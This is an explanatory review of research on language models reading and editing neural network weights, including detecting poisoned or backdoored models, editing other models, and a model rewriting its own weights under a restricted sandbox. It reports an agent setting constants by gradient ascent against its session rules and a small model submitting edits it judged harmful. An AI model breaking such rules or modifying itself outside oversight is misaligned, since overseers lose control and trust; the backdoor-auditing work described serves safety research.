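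The reader flagged 20% of the clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the reader's warnings would be right. Starting training from the reader that had learned the arithmetic lowered the AUC on the mix from 0.81 to 0.73, so simulating a network and noticing odd weights seem to be largely separate skills.

### What GPT-6 Astra could read

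Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra no special training. In their best-known experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train networks on simple grid versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, printed each network's 17,253 weights, and asked Astra which game the network played. Astra named Breakout with 99% confidence. Takehi and colleagues' other reading experiments allowed different tools, as Honnibal and Maier (2026) explain in *Weight-Space Programming*.

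| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,253 | Printed weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | about 24,000 | Printed weights only | 3 of 3 |
| Name the language of a text model and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python, without running the model | 6 of 6 attempts, all heads found |
| Pick the sycophantic model of two | 270 million | Python, without running the models | Failed in 4 of 4 attempts |
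| The same, with more access | 270 million | Python and attention patterns on texts Astra chose | 3 of 3 |

The logs are public, and Maier reports that an audit of all 1,125 model turns confirmed that Astra had only the tools each experiment allowed.

The result for copying heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier text, is the strongest because it could be compared with an independent measurement. The product of a head's matrices W_O and W_V describes what the head passes on, regardless of the input text. Astra found the heads by multiplying weight matrices, and its list exactly matched the measured heads in all three models. The prompt didn't mention this method, but Elhage and colleagues had published it years earlier, so Astra correctly applied a known technique.

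The language result is less certain. Astra chose among three languages with a stated confidence of only 48% to 62%, and the six attempts covered just three models. If a second attempt on the same model usually repeats the first, the evidence amounts to three right answers, which guessing would produce one time in 27.

Sycophancy is closer to what a safety auditor would want to find, but the weights alone were not enough to detect it. Astra succeeded later only after the models were run on up to 16 texts, although it saw just the attention patterns and not the outputs. Guessing would produce three correct choices between two models one time in eight.

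### A picture in the first layer

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the game and shape experiments three times with Astra and with Claude Opus 5.5. Both models named the game in 12 of 12 trials. Astra named the shape in 9 of 9 trials and Opus in 8 of 9. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on where the numbers were, not just on the prompt or on typical weight sizes.

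Other models were less reliable. Qwen3.8-27B had named all three games that Willison tried on a laptop, with one attempt each. When Goworek and colleagues ran 132 attempts on the four games, it was right 50 times, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights. At the rates they measured for Willison's three games, it would get all three right about 5% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no clear sign of reading the weights. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

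The shuffling test does not show which part of the network the models read. Each game network receives a 10 by 10 grid in five channels, which the prompt labels as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the 500 inputs connects to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights (93%) link a known square in a labeled channel to the first hidden layer.

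Training turns these weights into a rough map of the game. For input i and hidden unit j, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂W_ji = δ_j · x_i

where δ_j measures how much unit j affects the loss. If the paddle never reaches a square, x_i is always 0 for that square in the agent channel, and the weight keeps its small initial value. The overall size of the 32 weights leaving an input, √(Σ_j W_ji²), therefore shows roughly where each kind of object appeared during training.

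Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, calculated these sizes with three lines of Python and plotted them as heatmaps. The paddle in Breakout appears as a line along the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is visible. Goedecke argues that a person who saw the heatmaps without titles could name at least three of the four games. Goedecke did not test this prediction on people, and one commenter disagreed with it. The prediction seems plausible for someone who knows these games and sees the channel labels.

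But Astra had no heatmap, so it had to find the pattern in a long list of numbers. Goedecke calls this superhuman mental arithmetic but not superhuman research. An experiment by Eam and Skye suggests that Astra is unusually good at this kind of task. They gave it the colour values of a playing card as a plain list, without the picture's width or height, and told it to use tools only to read the file. It guessed the jack of spades, and guessed it again after they narrowed the picture from 100 pixels to 94.

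### Where things are and what they do

If Astra mainly reads the map, it should struggle with rules that are not about position. Goworek and colleagues tested this with three games that Takehi and colleagues had not used. They designed two of the games and trained the networks themselves, so Astra could not have seen the weights before.

Astra recovered the layout every time. For a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier version of the network, trained for only ten million steps, had used six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. The player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action, but Astra incorrectly described the player as avoiding that action and collecting moles by stepping on them.

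In another game, an asteroid falls toward a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described a player moving down past moving hazards toward a target. This is nearly right, but Astra never identified the ship as the source of the hazards. It called the game Frogger in all three runs.

The remaining game was a shooter in which the player never leaves the middle row and fires with "up" and "down". In one of three runs, Astra inferred with 64% confidence that these actions fire at targets, because they had strong weights even though the player never moved vertically. This inference combines information from the first layer and the actions, so Astra can sometimes use more than the map, though not reliably.

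Models do much better on networks that a language model has written. Goworek and colleagues took a Breakout network whose weights Astra had chosen and asked Astra and Opus, in separate sessions, to translate it into Python. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two hidden units tracked the ball's direction, four predicted where it would land, and the network ignored the bricks.

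That network was unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and it used six of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights were in the hundreds, which makes units act like switches. In a network trained in the usual way, nearly all weights are nonzero, with a typical size of 0.08. The exact match shows that the models can recover a simple plan from weights that encode one, which is much easier than working out what a trained network has learned.

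### The same structure with the wrong names

Image classifiers contain fewer clues than the labelled game grids. When Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the printed weights of small classifiers, the prompt named the input channels only as red, green and blue and left the outputs unnamed.

Opus did some impressive arithmetic without tools. Ahmed had stopped one network after three training updates. Some layers keep a running average of how much their inputs vary, which starts at 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old value. If the new measurements are small, the average after three updates is about

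0.9³ = 0.729

Opus saw values close to this and correctly inferred about three updates.

Opus worked out that a classifier of Japanese characters had been trained on grey images, although the prompt described them as colour. If the three colour channels are identical, their weights receive identical gradients, so the differences between them never change during training. The usual starting values lie between about −0.19 and 0.19, so no difference can exceed 0.385, and none did. The reasoning is valid, but this evidence was weaker than it looked, because two networks trained on colour photos of fast food also stayed below the limit. Opus then mistook the characters for handwritten digits from MNIST, a much better-known dataset.

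Ahmed's most useful control changed the order of the outputs. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, has vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six. Opus recognised the dataset from a trained network's weights and found this split. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, and moved the labels to match, which leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. Opus found the split in its new position but still assumed the standard order. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong; for example, it read cars and trucks as deer and horses.

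A reader that had traced the features from the pixels to the outputs could have recognised the vehicles wherever they were. Opus seems to have found a real pattern in the last layer and taken the names from memory. In another network, which classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Opus correctly linked a green feature to output 4, which stood for trees, but called that output "frog".

Ahmed ran the reordering test and most of the other tests only once. Tracing 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may also be too much for any reader, so Opus might still be able to trace a smaller network or do better with code. But a correct dataset name is weak evidence that a model understood the weights, because Opus still guessed CIFAR-10 with shuffled weights, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

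### Auditing language models from their weights

Safety researchers want to find a model's hidden behaviours before anyone triggers them. To test whether a language model could do this by reading weights, Goworek and colleagues trained 190-million-weight language models, some of which were poisoned to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular keyword. Astra received the printed weights of a clean model and a poisoned one and had to identify the poisoned one. It could read and write files but not run code.

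Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples were part of the training data from the start. When they came only in extra training at the end, it chose correctly in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. A model poisoned at the end differed from the clean model only by small changes spread over all its weights, so there was much less to notice.

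In all 10 correct runs, Astra relied on the same clue. A few special tokens that rarely appear in normal text had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one. Astra took these tokens to be the trigger. They probably came from the gibberish, which used tokens from the whole vocabulary. For the other poisoned model, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model stopped early.

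Another test used four LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two gave the model a harmless persona, and the others made it lie or run scams. Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would do this well about 1% of the time if the trials were independent, but they reused the same four adapters, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. With adapters that made the model refuse requests or insert malicious links only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance.

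Astra did not identify a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests. Its successes would help an auditor decide which of two models to examine first, if the auditor already knows that one of them is bad. They also depended, as before, on reading weights at the network's input or output. An embedding table has one row per token, so the clue about special tokens was already labelled, like the squares in the game networks.

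Models can examine more of a network when they can run code. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) let models analyse weights numerically but not run the networks, and a monitor checked for calculations that together amounted to a forward pass. The ten reading tasks included naming the environment a network had trained in, finding copying heads, and using the weight difference to identify a concept taught by fine-tuning. The benchmark also rearranged or rotated the weights without changing the network's function, so that models could not rely on remembered positions.

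OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 on these tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.74, the smaller Claude models Haiku and Sonnet at 0.67 and 0.66, and DeepSeek v4-flash at 0.47. Each score averages one or two runs per task, so small differences mean little. Suspected rule violations also counted as zero pending review, and nobody had reviewed them yet. The high scores show that strong models can apply known methods of analysis well, but not how much a model could read without code.

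### How far this is from self-reading

Most of these networks are tiny compared with the model reading them. Qwen3.8-27B has about 1.6 million times as many weights as the game networks, and the reader in *Weight Oracles* had about 1.5 million times as many as its targets. Qwen was still about 140 times larger than each of the 190-million-weight models it was tested on. At four tokens per number, one of those models would take up about 760 million tokens. Qwen reached its limit after about 10 million, so it could have read at most around 1% of the weights.

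Making a model larger does not help it read its own weights, because it then has more weights to read. The shortcuts that worked on small networks also cover less of a large one. In a game network, 93% of the weights connect to a labelled input. A language model has named tokens at its input and output, but the dozens of layers between them work on vectors whose entries have no names. To study these layers in its own network, a model needs code that reduces billions of weights to a few measurements, and it usually needs test runs to show which measurements matter.

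## Editing weights by reasoning, in another model and in itself

A language model that can run code on a network's weights can change them as well as read them. In the experiments below, a language model decides which weights to change and by how much. It can usually test the result, but it has no gradient to show whether to raise or lower each weight.

### Weakening one direction

One basic edit weakens what a matrix writes along a single direction. Suppose a layer adds y = Wx to the residual stream. If the editor has found a direction u, of length 1, that goes with some unwanted behaviour, it replaces W with

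W − αuuᵀW

For any input x, the layer then adds

y − αu(u · y)

The dot product u · y measures how much of the output y points along u. The edit removes a fraction α of that component and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

For example, if W = [[2, 0], [1, 3]], where each inner pair is a row, u = (1, 0) and α = 0.5, then uuᵀW is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], because u picks out the first row. Subtracting half of this from W leaves [[1, 0], [1, 3]]. For the input (1, 1), the output changes from (2, 4) to (1, 4). With α = 1, the edit would remove the output's component along u, and with a larger α it would reverse that component's sign.

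An editor can find u the way researchers make a steering vector, by comparing activations with and without the behaviour. Researchers had already used this edit to stop chat models from refusing requests, but they chose the behaviour, the examples, the layers and α themselves. In weight-space programming, a language model makes most of these choices.

### Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B

Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths. Astra could write Python and run the small model, but could not write a training loop. Honnibal points out that this experiment did not rely on reading printed weights, unlike those in which Astra named a game.

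Astra found that Qwen often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, a problem that Qwen's documentation warns about. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of Qwen's answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Barry explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) that the residual stream shifts in a consistent direction while the model is looping. Astra edited two layers so that their output pushes in the opposite direction. The edit changed 131,072 of roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%, according to *GPT-6 Astra 爆改 Qwen 大脑* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

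| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reach the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The score for following instructions rose too, which makes sense if the model had also been looping on those tasks.

The edit subtracts uvᵀ from W, where v determines which columns change and by how much. This is slightly more general than the basic edit, which sets v = αWᵀu and usually changes every column. Astra spent about eight hours and 28 runs of the model choosing which weights to change. Barry noticed that most of this search amounted to a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. Two such solutions, which took about a minute each, did the same job with an eighth as many changed weights. Adding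 a steering vector while the model runs also worked. However, Barry had Astra's finished edit to start from, so his shortcut replaces Astra's search but not its diagnosis. Willison notes Goedecke's objection that Astra had taken the same steps a human researcher would.

### An obstacle removed

Takehi and colleagues used the same sampling settings before and after the edit, so the edit caused the improvement. But those settings made the original model look unusually weak. Qwen3.5-0.8B's long "thinking" mode is off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with thinking on and the same token limit. The edited model's 48.1% is in the middle of this range. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports an audit in which changing the configuration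 recovered much of the performance. Astra therefore raised one mode of the model to about the level another mode already reached, and a third of the answers still ran out of tokens.

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Gemma's maths score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. If Astra could add mathematical skill to a network, Gemma should have improved as well, although a model this small may be an especially hard case. Takehi and colleagues conclude that editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but could not add an ability the model lacked.

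An editor that understands its target well should be able to tell in advance which of these two situations it faces. Marasini and colleagues included five such tasks in *WeightBench*, mixing edits they considered impossible with difficult but possible ones. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task, about what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.260. Models also did worse at repairs than at reading. GPT-6.1-sol had the best repair score, 0.571, but it skipped the four tasks about looping. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 0.404. When the target was a language model, no model came close to matching a repair fitted with gradients.

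### Writing a skill into the weights

A model can also fail at a task it is able to do because the prompt does not bring out the ability. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) studied six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite. With a bare prompt, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0% to 3%, usually because it copied the input. With 16 examples in the prompt, it averaged 89.3%. Four frontier models then received the 16 examples and up to 50 runs of the small model, and had to make it do the task with no examples in the prompt.

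The editors' finished edits averaged between 88.5% and 93.0%, while fine-tuning on the same examples gave 86.5% to 88.2%. In most runs, the editor measured the direction that the examples add to the residual stream and wrote it into the weights. A typical edit used a few MLP units that respond to the prompt's format and add that direction. The editors had an advantage in this comparison because they knew the tasks and wrote extra examples. When they could use only the 16 given examples, Astra's average fell to 81.0%, below every fine-tuning method.

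The edits also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. When the prompt was rewritten as a question and answer, accuracy after Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%. The unedited model, given examples in the prompt, still scored 89%. Telling the editor that the score would cover four wordings raised the average over those wordings from 32% to 78%. Much of the weakness therefore came from editors optimising for the one format they were given.

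These edits still made use of something the small model could already do. In late November 2026, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, reported a stronger result. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 added new attention heads and MLP units to the existing layers of two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. A gate g multiplies the output of each new part:

x ← x + Original(x) + g(x) · New(x)

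The gate is exactly zero unless the prompt is the kind that the part was written for. On more than a million tokens of unrelated text, the models with the combined modules made the same predictions as the unmodified models at the same numerical precision.

One of the added skills was multiplication. The unmodified Qwen2.5-1.5B almost never multiplied long numbers correctly, even when it wrote out its reasoning. The agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 6 digits, but at the lengths where the original had failed, up to 20 digits, the finished modules solved every test problem. A LoRA adapter trained on as much data as the agent's budget allowed was right 1.3% of the time on Qwen and 2.1% on Gemma. Another skill was tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. Qwen had done no better than chance at this, even with the method explained in its prompt, but it averaged over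 99% with the modules.

Modules for six such tasks raised Qwen's score on a set of 24 reasoning tasks from 19.95 to 41.05. The Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored at most 35.01. Results on the other 18 tasks did not change, so the model did not become better at reasoning in general.

The agent worked from a manual based on earlier development sessions. For multiplication, tracking swaps and a puzzle about liars, the manual contained designs that had worked, including the algorithm, the positions in the prompt that could serve as triggers, and mistakes to avoid, so the official sessions on these tasks test whether a fresh agent can turn a documented design into correct weights. For two other tasks, following directions on a path and evaluating logical expressions, the manual gave only the rules, the answer format and general advice. The agent designed those circuits itself, and every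 module it finished scored 100%, although three of the twenty sessions ran out of time.

An audit found that the agent had set some constants by gradient ascent in 13 of 55 sessions, against the letter of the rules. The breach was minor because the agent had not used the answers to any task examples to set them.

These results refute the general claim that an edit can't add an ability. The abilities the agent added are narrow, though. Each module responds to a fixed template, and in one session accuracy fell as low as 76.8% when the wording changed. An earlier module for addition worked only on its own kind of question and didn't help with word problems. The agent had in effect written a small program and connected it to the model's inputs and outputs. To do this, it had to find out how the model represents digits and names, but not how the model reasons.

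### A model at work on its own weights

In all these cases the editor was a much stronger model than its target. Fan and colleagues removed that difference by giving Qwen3.5-27B its own weights to edit, which they call self-rewriting. In the task text, they tell the model that the weights are its own and ask it to improve at competition maths by changing them.

A session begins with a diagnosis. The model answers 256 practice problems and receives the graded answers, along with the share that were right, the share that ran out of tokens, and the share of those that ended in repetition. It then works in turns, choosing one of three actions each time:

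- Run Python code that can load, analyse and replace its weight matrices.
- Answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both.
- Record its activations on texts it chooses.

It may run code 200 times and use the other two actions 20 times in total. Fan and colleagues call these 20 uses forward passes, but a single one can produce hundreds of complete answers. In the sessions that gave the largest gains, each use was limited to 128 answers of up to 4,096 tokens, so a model could generate up to about 10 million tokens of test answers in one session.

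The Python session blocks gradients and optimisers. It also blocks code that loads a model, starts another process or uses the network, so the model can run itself only through the 20 counted requests. The model can't edit the token embeddings, the final rescaling step or the output matrix, and it can't multiply a whole matrix by one number, because that could act like a change in sampling temperature.

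The instructions also supply much of the method. They advise the model to look at its unfinished answers first, find the components behind the failure, try edits at several strengths and keep only those that help on other problems. Ready-made functions compute the difference between two groups of activations and apply the edit W − αuuᵀW. The model still has to choose the examples, layers and strength.

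To judge an edit, the model can run a paired test, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem i with n answers, let g be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The change on that problem is

d_i = (1/n) Σ_j (g_ij after − g_ij before)

The result is the average of d_i over m problems, with a standard error of

√( Σ_i (d_i − d̄)² / (m(m − 1)) )

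where d̄ is that average. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some problems being harder than others, so a small effect is easier to detect.

### Ten sessions and an earlier pair

In its first session, the 27B model found that some of its answers ended in a loop. One repeated four sentences about being ready to give the final answer until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The model recorded its activations and found that they returned to nearly the same state every 32 tokens. It used the difference between the activations of a looping answer and a finished one as its direction u, and removed half of that direction from ten weight matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but not on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew it.

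In the second session, Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, which made tests much faster. At this limit, 80.5% of the answers ran out of tokens, and 96% of those that finished were right. The model first edited late layers, where its finished and unfinished answers differed most, but in its tests this mostly made results worse. It eventually estimated a direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and removed 5% of it from the two output matrices of layer 8. On 39 practice problems, its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 new problems with the limit back at 16,384 tokens, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%, which just passed the significance test Fan and colleagues had fixed in advance (p = 0.038).

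They then changed the procedure to let the model compare up to four edits at once. Before the model submitted an edit, the system tested it on reserved practice problems that the model could not see. In two sessions under an early version of this procedure, the model submitted nothing. The table shows the next eight sessions, with changes in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Check at 4,096 tokens | New problems at 16,384 tokens |
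|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction reversed in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | | |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The best edit raised accuracy on the 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points (95% interval 5.0 to 8.1). Each model answered every problem eight times. Chance would produce a gain this large less than once in 100,000 tests, so the gain is real. The smaller gain from session 2 is also real, but the one from session 1 could easily be noise.

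The model deserves credit for the five withdrawals. In three sessions everything it tried had failed its own tests, and in the other two it gave up its edit after the check showed almost no effect. The check was less useful for ranking edits. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result at 4,096 tokens but very different results at 16,384, so a gain at one token limit poorly predicts the gain at another.

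### Whether the gains build on one another

Fan and colleagues started every session from the original weights. When a session submitted an edit, it replaced the previous one, and the next session did not see it or build on it. They nevertheless write that the model keeps getting better, with each edit improving on the last. Their graph shows the accuracy of "the model in use" rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%.

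The sessions differed only in the random seed for the model's replies, so their order is meaningless. Three different results in random order form a rising sequence one time in six. If session 8 had come first, the results would have peaked and then declined, unless someone had kept the best edit. The experiment is better described as eight independent attempts, two of which clearly worked.

Fan and colleagues list starting a session from the edited weights as future work. This would be a much harder test, because the first edit may already have fixed the easiest problem, and two edits that each help alone may interfere when combined.

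### What the edits changed

As with Astra's target, the main failure was answers that never finished. An answer counts as wrong if the model is still thinking when it reaches the token limit. Dividing the share of right answers by the share that did not run out of tokens gives the accuracy among finished answers:

| Weights | Right | Ran out of tokens | Right among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86% |
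| After session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86% |
| After session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86% |

Accuracy among finished answers stayed at 86%, so the whole gain could be explained by the edits letting more answers finish. The extra finished answers may be to harder problems, in which case the constant accuracy could hide a small improvement in reasoning, but the figures can be explained without one.

In the original model, 33.6% of all answers ran out of tokens but only 5.6% looped, so most unfinished answers were just long. Some might have finished without the edit if the token limit had been higher. Finishing sooner saves money and time, but that is different from solving problems the model could not solve before.

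The edit in session 8 is also very simple. In 48 of its 64 layers, Qwen3.5-27B uses linear attention. Leaving out some details, each token updates the running summary S of earlier tokens as

S ← e^(−aΔ) S + new information

where a larger time-step bias increases Δ, so older information fades faster. The model added 0.5 to this bias in all 48 layers. It explained that faster fading would keep its long reasoning from getting stuck, but Fan and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. An engineer could try the same change at a few different values without examining any activations.

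Session 2 used a direction u that the model had measured in its activations. It subtracted five times the projection onto u, the basic edit with α = 5. This multiplies the part of the layer's output along u by 1 − 5 = −4, reversing it and making it four times as large. The edit is in layer 63, the last layer, so it acts almost directly on the scores for the next token. It might make the model more likely to write the marker that ends its thinking.

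### The damaged copy

When an edit fails to help, the editor may be incompetent, or the weights may contain nothing that a small edit could fix. Fan and colleagues therefore also created a fault that they knew an edit could repair. They replaced eight rows of the layer 30 MLP's output matrix with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's typical variation. Noise at 20 or 60 times that variation had barely affected the model, but at 200 times the damaged copy solved none of its 64 starting problems.

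The 27B model knew only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupted. It saw its activations grow sharply with depth and guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers. Several repairs based on this guess failed. It then computed a simple statistic for the output matrices of every layer:

ratio = largest absolute weight / median absolute weight

The damaged matrix had a ratio of 1,397, and no other matrix exceeded 162.3. The model capped weights at 15 times the median of their matrix. It applied this cap to the damaged matrix and, because it still treated the damage as widespread, to 19 matrices in the first eleven layers.

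Fan and colleagues tested the two parts of the repair separately on 200 new problems:

| Weights | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Full repair, 20 matrices | 33.0% |
| Only the matrix in layer 30 | 55.0% |
| Only the other 19 matrices | 0.5% |

The model had identified the right matrix, and its change there almost completely repaired the damage, but its changes to the healthy matrices then lowered the score by 22 points. It had tests left and could have checked the parts separately, which Fan and colleagues asked for in the later procedure.

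The model tested the repair on maths problems, but the repair also improved performance on image questions. On six sets of these questions, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. No session had included an image, so this is good evidence that the edit removed the cause of the failure.

The repair didn't restore the original weights. The repaired rows were almost uncorrelated with the originals (cosine similarity 0.002) and about ten times as long. The rule just made the noise small enough for the rest of the network to function. Setting the eight rows to zero would have brought them closer to the original values (a distance of 3.85 instead of 39.9). The fault was also unusually easy to locate, because one matrix stood out by a factor of eight on a standard measurement. Subtle damage spread over many matrices would be a harder test.

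The intact model did all the reasoning in the repair, so it was closer to a physician treating a sick twin than to Fan and colleagues' comparison, a physician who falls ill and treats themself. The damaged copy produced broken text and could hardly have run the session itself. A model with a milder fault might be able to repair itself while working with the damage it is trying to find, but no session tested this.

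### The smaller models

Fan and colleagues ran the same two tasks on Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. None improved itself or repaired its copy.

The 2B model never made an edit. Nine out of ten pieces of code it wrote to work on its own weights failed, and it once described itself as a text model with no neural network weights to edit.

The 4B model edited its weights by guesswork, including adding random noise to parts of them. In each of 17 paired tests, the original solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits, eventually changing 240 tensors, and withdrew them only at the end.

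The 9B model also relied mostly on noise. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but still submitted them. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

In the repair task, the 9B model once printed the spread of every MLP output matrix. The damaged matrix had a spread of 0.0985, and no other was above 0.0124, but the model did not comment on this outlier. The 4B model misread an error in its own statistics and identified layer 21 as damaged, when the damage was in layer 15.

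These failures look like what we would expect from weaker models in any long debugging task. The models wrote faulty code, misread results and designed poor tests. Fan and colleagues conclude that scale improved the experiment around the edit more than the edit itself. They also say that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale, but their evidence is too limited to support that claim. Each small model had one analysed session per task, and all four sizes belong to one family. The 27B model also submitted nothing at the token limit that all sizes shared. It succeeded after the researchers gave it a shorter limit and later a better testing procedure, neither of which the smaller models received.

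### Whether it matters that the weights are its own

Fan and colleagues report no control that separates editing oneself from editing another model. Their tests compare edited weights with unedited ones, which shows whether an edit worked but not whether the model had an advantage in editing itself. They could give the 27B model's weights and diagnosis to a different model of similar ability, and give the 27B model another model's weights. If each model edited both sets of weights equally well, it would make no difference whose weights they were. An even easier test would leave out the sentence that tells the model whose weights it is editing.

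There is little reason to expect a model to have a large advantage over another editor when editing its own weights. Another editor could receive the same files, and because the model reads its activations as numbers, having layers built to work with those vectors doesn't help it. Familiarity with its own style of reasoning may be of some use, but both it and another editor would be able to read its answers. Astra diagnosed a similar failure in a different model from the same family.

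Fan and colleagues also omitted ordinary comparisons with random edits of the same size, a script that tries a few values of the time-step bias, and fine-tuning on the practice problems. They ruled out edits that might imitate a change in sampling temperature, but did not measure how much a change in sampling would help. The results with Qwen3.5-0.8B make that comparison seem especially important. Skianis and Likas included random edits, scripted edits and fine-tuning in their study of small models, so such baselines are practical.

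Despite these caveats, a 27-billion-weight model found a useful edit to its own weights without help from a stronger model. It is still unclear whether it mattered that the weights were its own. The 27B model could be tested first on the damaged 9B copy, which is convenient because that copy's editor had already printed the number that revealed the fault. If the 27B model can repair that copy as easily as its own, the difference between the two sessions comes from the editor's skill.

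## Whether deliberate self-modification needs self-interpretation

A model might have to interpret its own weights before it could change itself deliberately, to get a particular effect, even if it has no special talent for editing them. The work divides into five steps, and current methods handle some much better than others.

| Step | What it demands | How far current methods get |
|---|---|---|
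| Find the cause of a behaviour | Separating what produces the behaviour from what merely accompanies it | They find reasoning loops and crude damage, but rarely the trigger of a hidden behaviour |
| Predict what a change will do | Knowing the result before running the changed model | Mostly poorly, so editors try many edits and test each one |
| Write the change | Weights that do what the editor intends | Well for weakening a direction or adding a short algorithm, poorly for tasks that resist being written as a program |
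| Detect side effects | Noticing changes that nobody set out to make | Benchmarks catch common changes and miss rare ones |
| Repeat from the improved model | Later edits that add to earlier ones | Untested in the sessions of Fan and colleagues, which all began from the original weights |

The November 2026 experiments made the first step easier than usual. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt for GPT-6 Astra named looping as a possible problem with Qwen3.5-0.8B, though it didn't explain how to fix the problem. Fan and colleagues likewise gave their model a starting diagnosis that pointed to unfinished answers. A model that had to find its own worst fault among everything it does would have a much more open-ended task.

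Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine sets the strictest standard for the second step. It is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Fan and colleagues replaced the proof with paired tests. Astra came closer to real prediction in an experiment with a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The network controlling the car had failed all 256 attempts. According to Maier, Astra changed 3.5% of the network's weights in a single edit, without tools, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, although this was one edit to one small network.

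With the language model, Astra depended much more on testing. Its edit raised the MATH-500 score to 14.1% when it could run Qwen 25 times, and to 48.1% with 50 runs. The score for following instructions was lower with 25 runs (39.9%) than with 10 (49.0%). Takehi and colleagues tested each budget once, so some of this may be chance. Still, an editor that could predict the effects of its changes should not need so many trials.

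### The case for editing by reasoning

Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimise the weights of neural networks by reasoning about them. Their reason is that present training methods build in only very simple assumptions. Adam, one of the most common, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average s of the gradient's square. Leaving out some corrections, it then updates every weight by the same rule:

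θ_i ← θ_i − η · m_i / √s_i

Here η is the step size. The rule uses no knowledge of what each weight does in the network. A language model could use such knowledge, for example to change only the two layers that push a model into a loop.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks from scratch. Its three networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307. A network that Takehi and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps scored 25, although better-tuned training would probably have done much better. Breakout has a simple winning strategy of working out where the ball will land and moving there. Classifying handwritten digits has no such strategy, and Astra's networks averaged 49.6% accuracy on that task. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and ordinary training of the same kind of network gave 96.7%.

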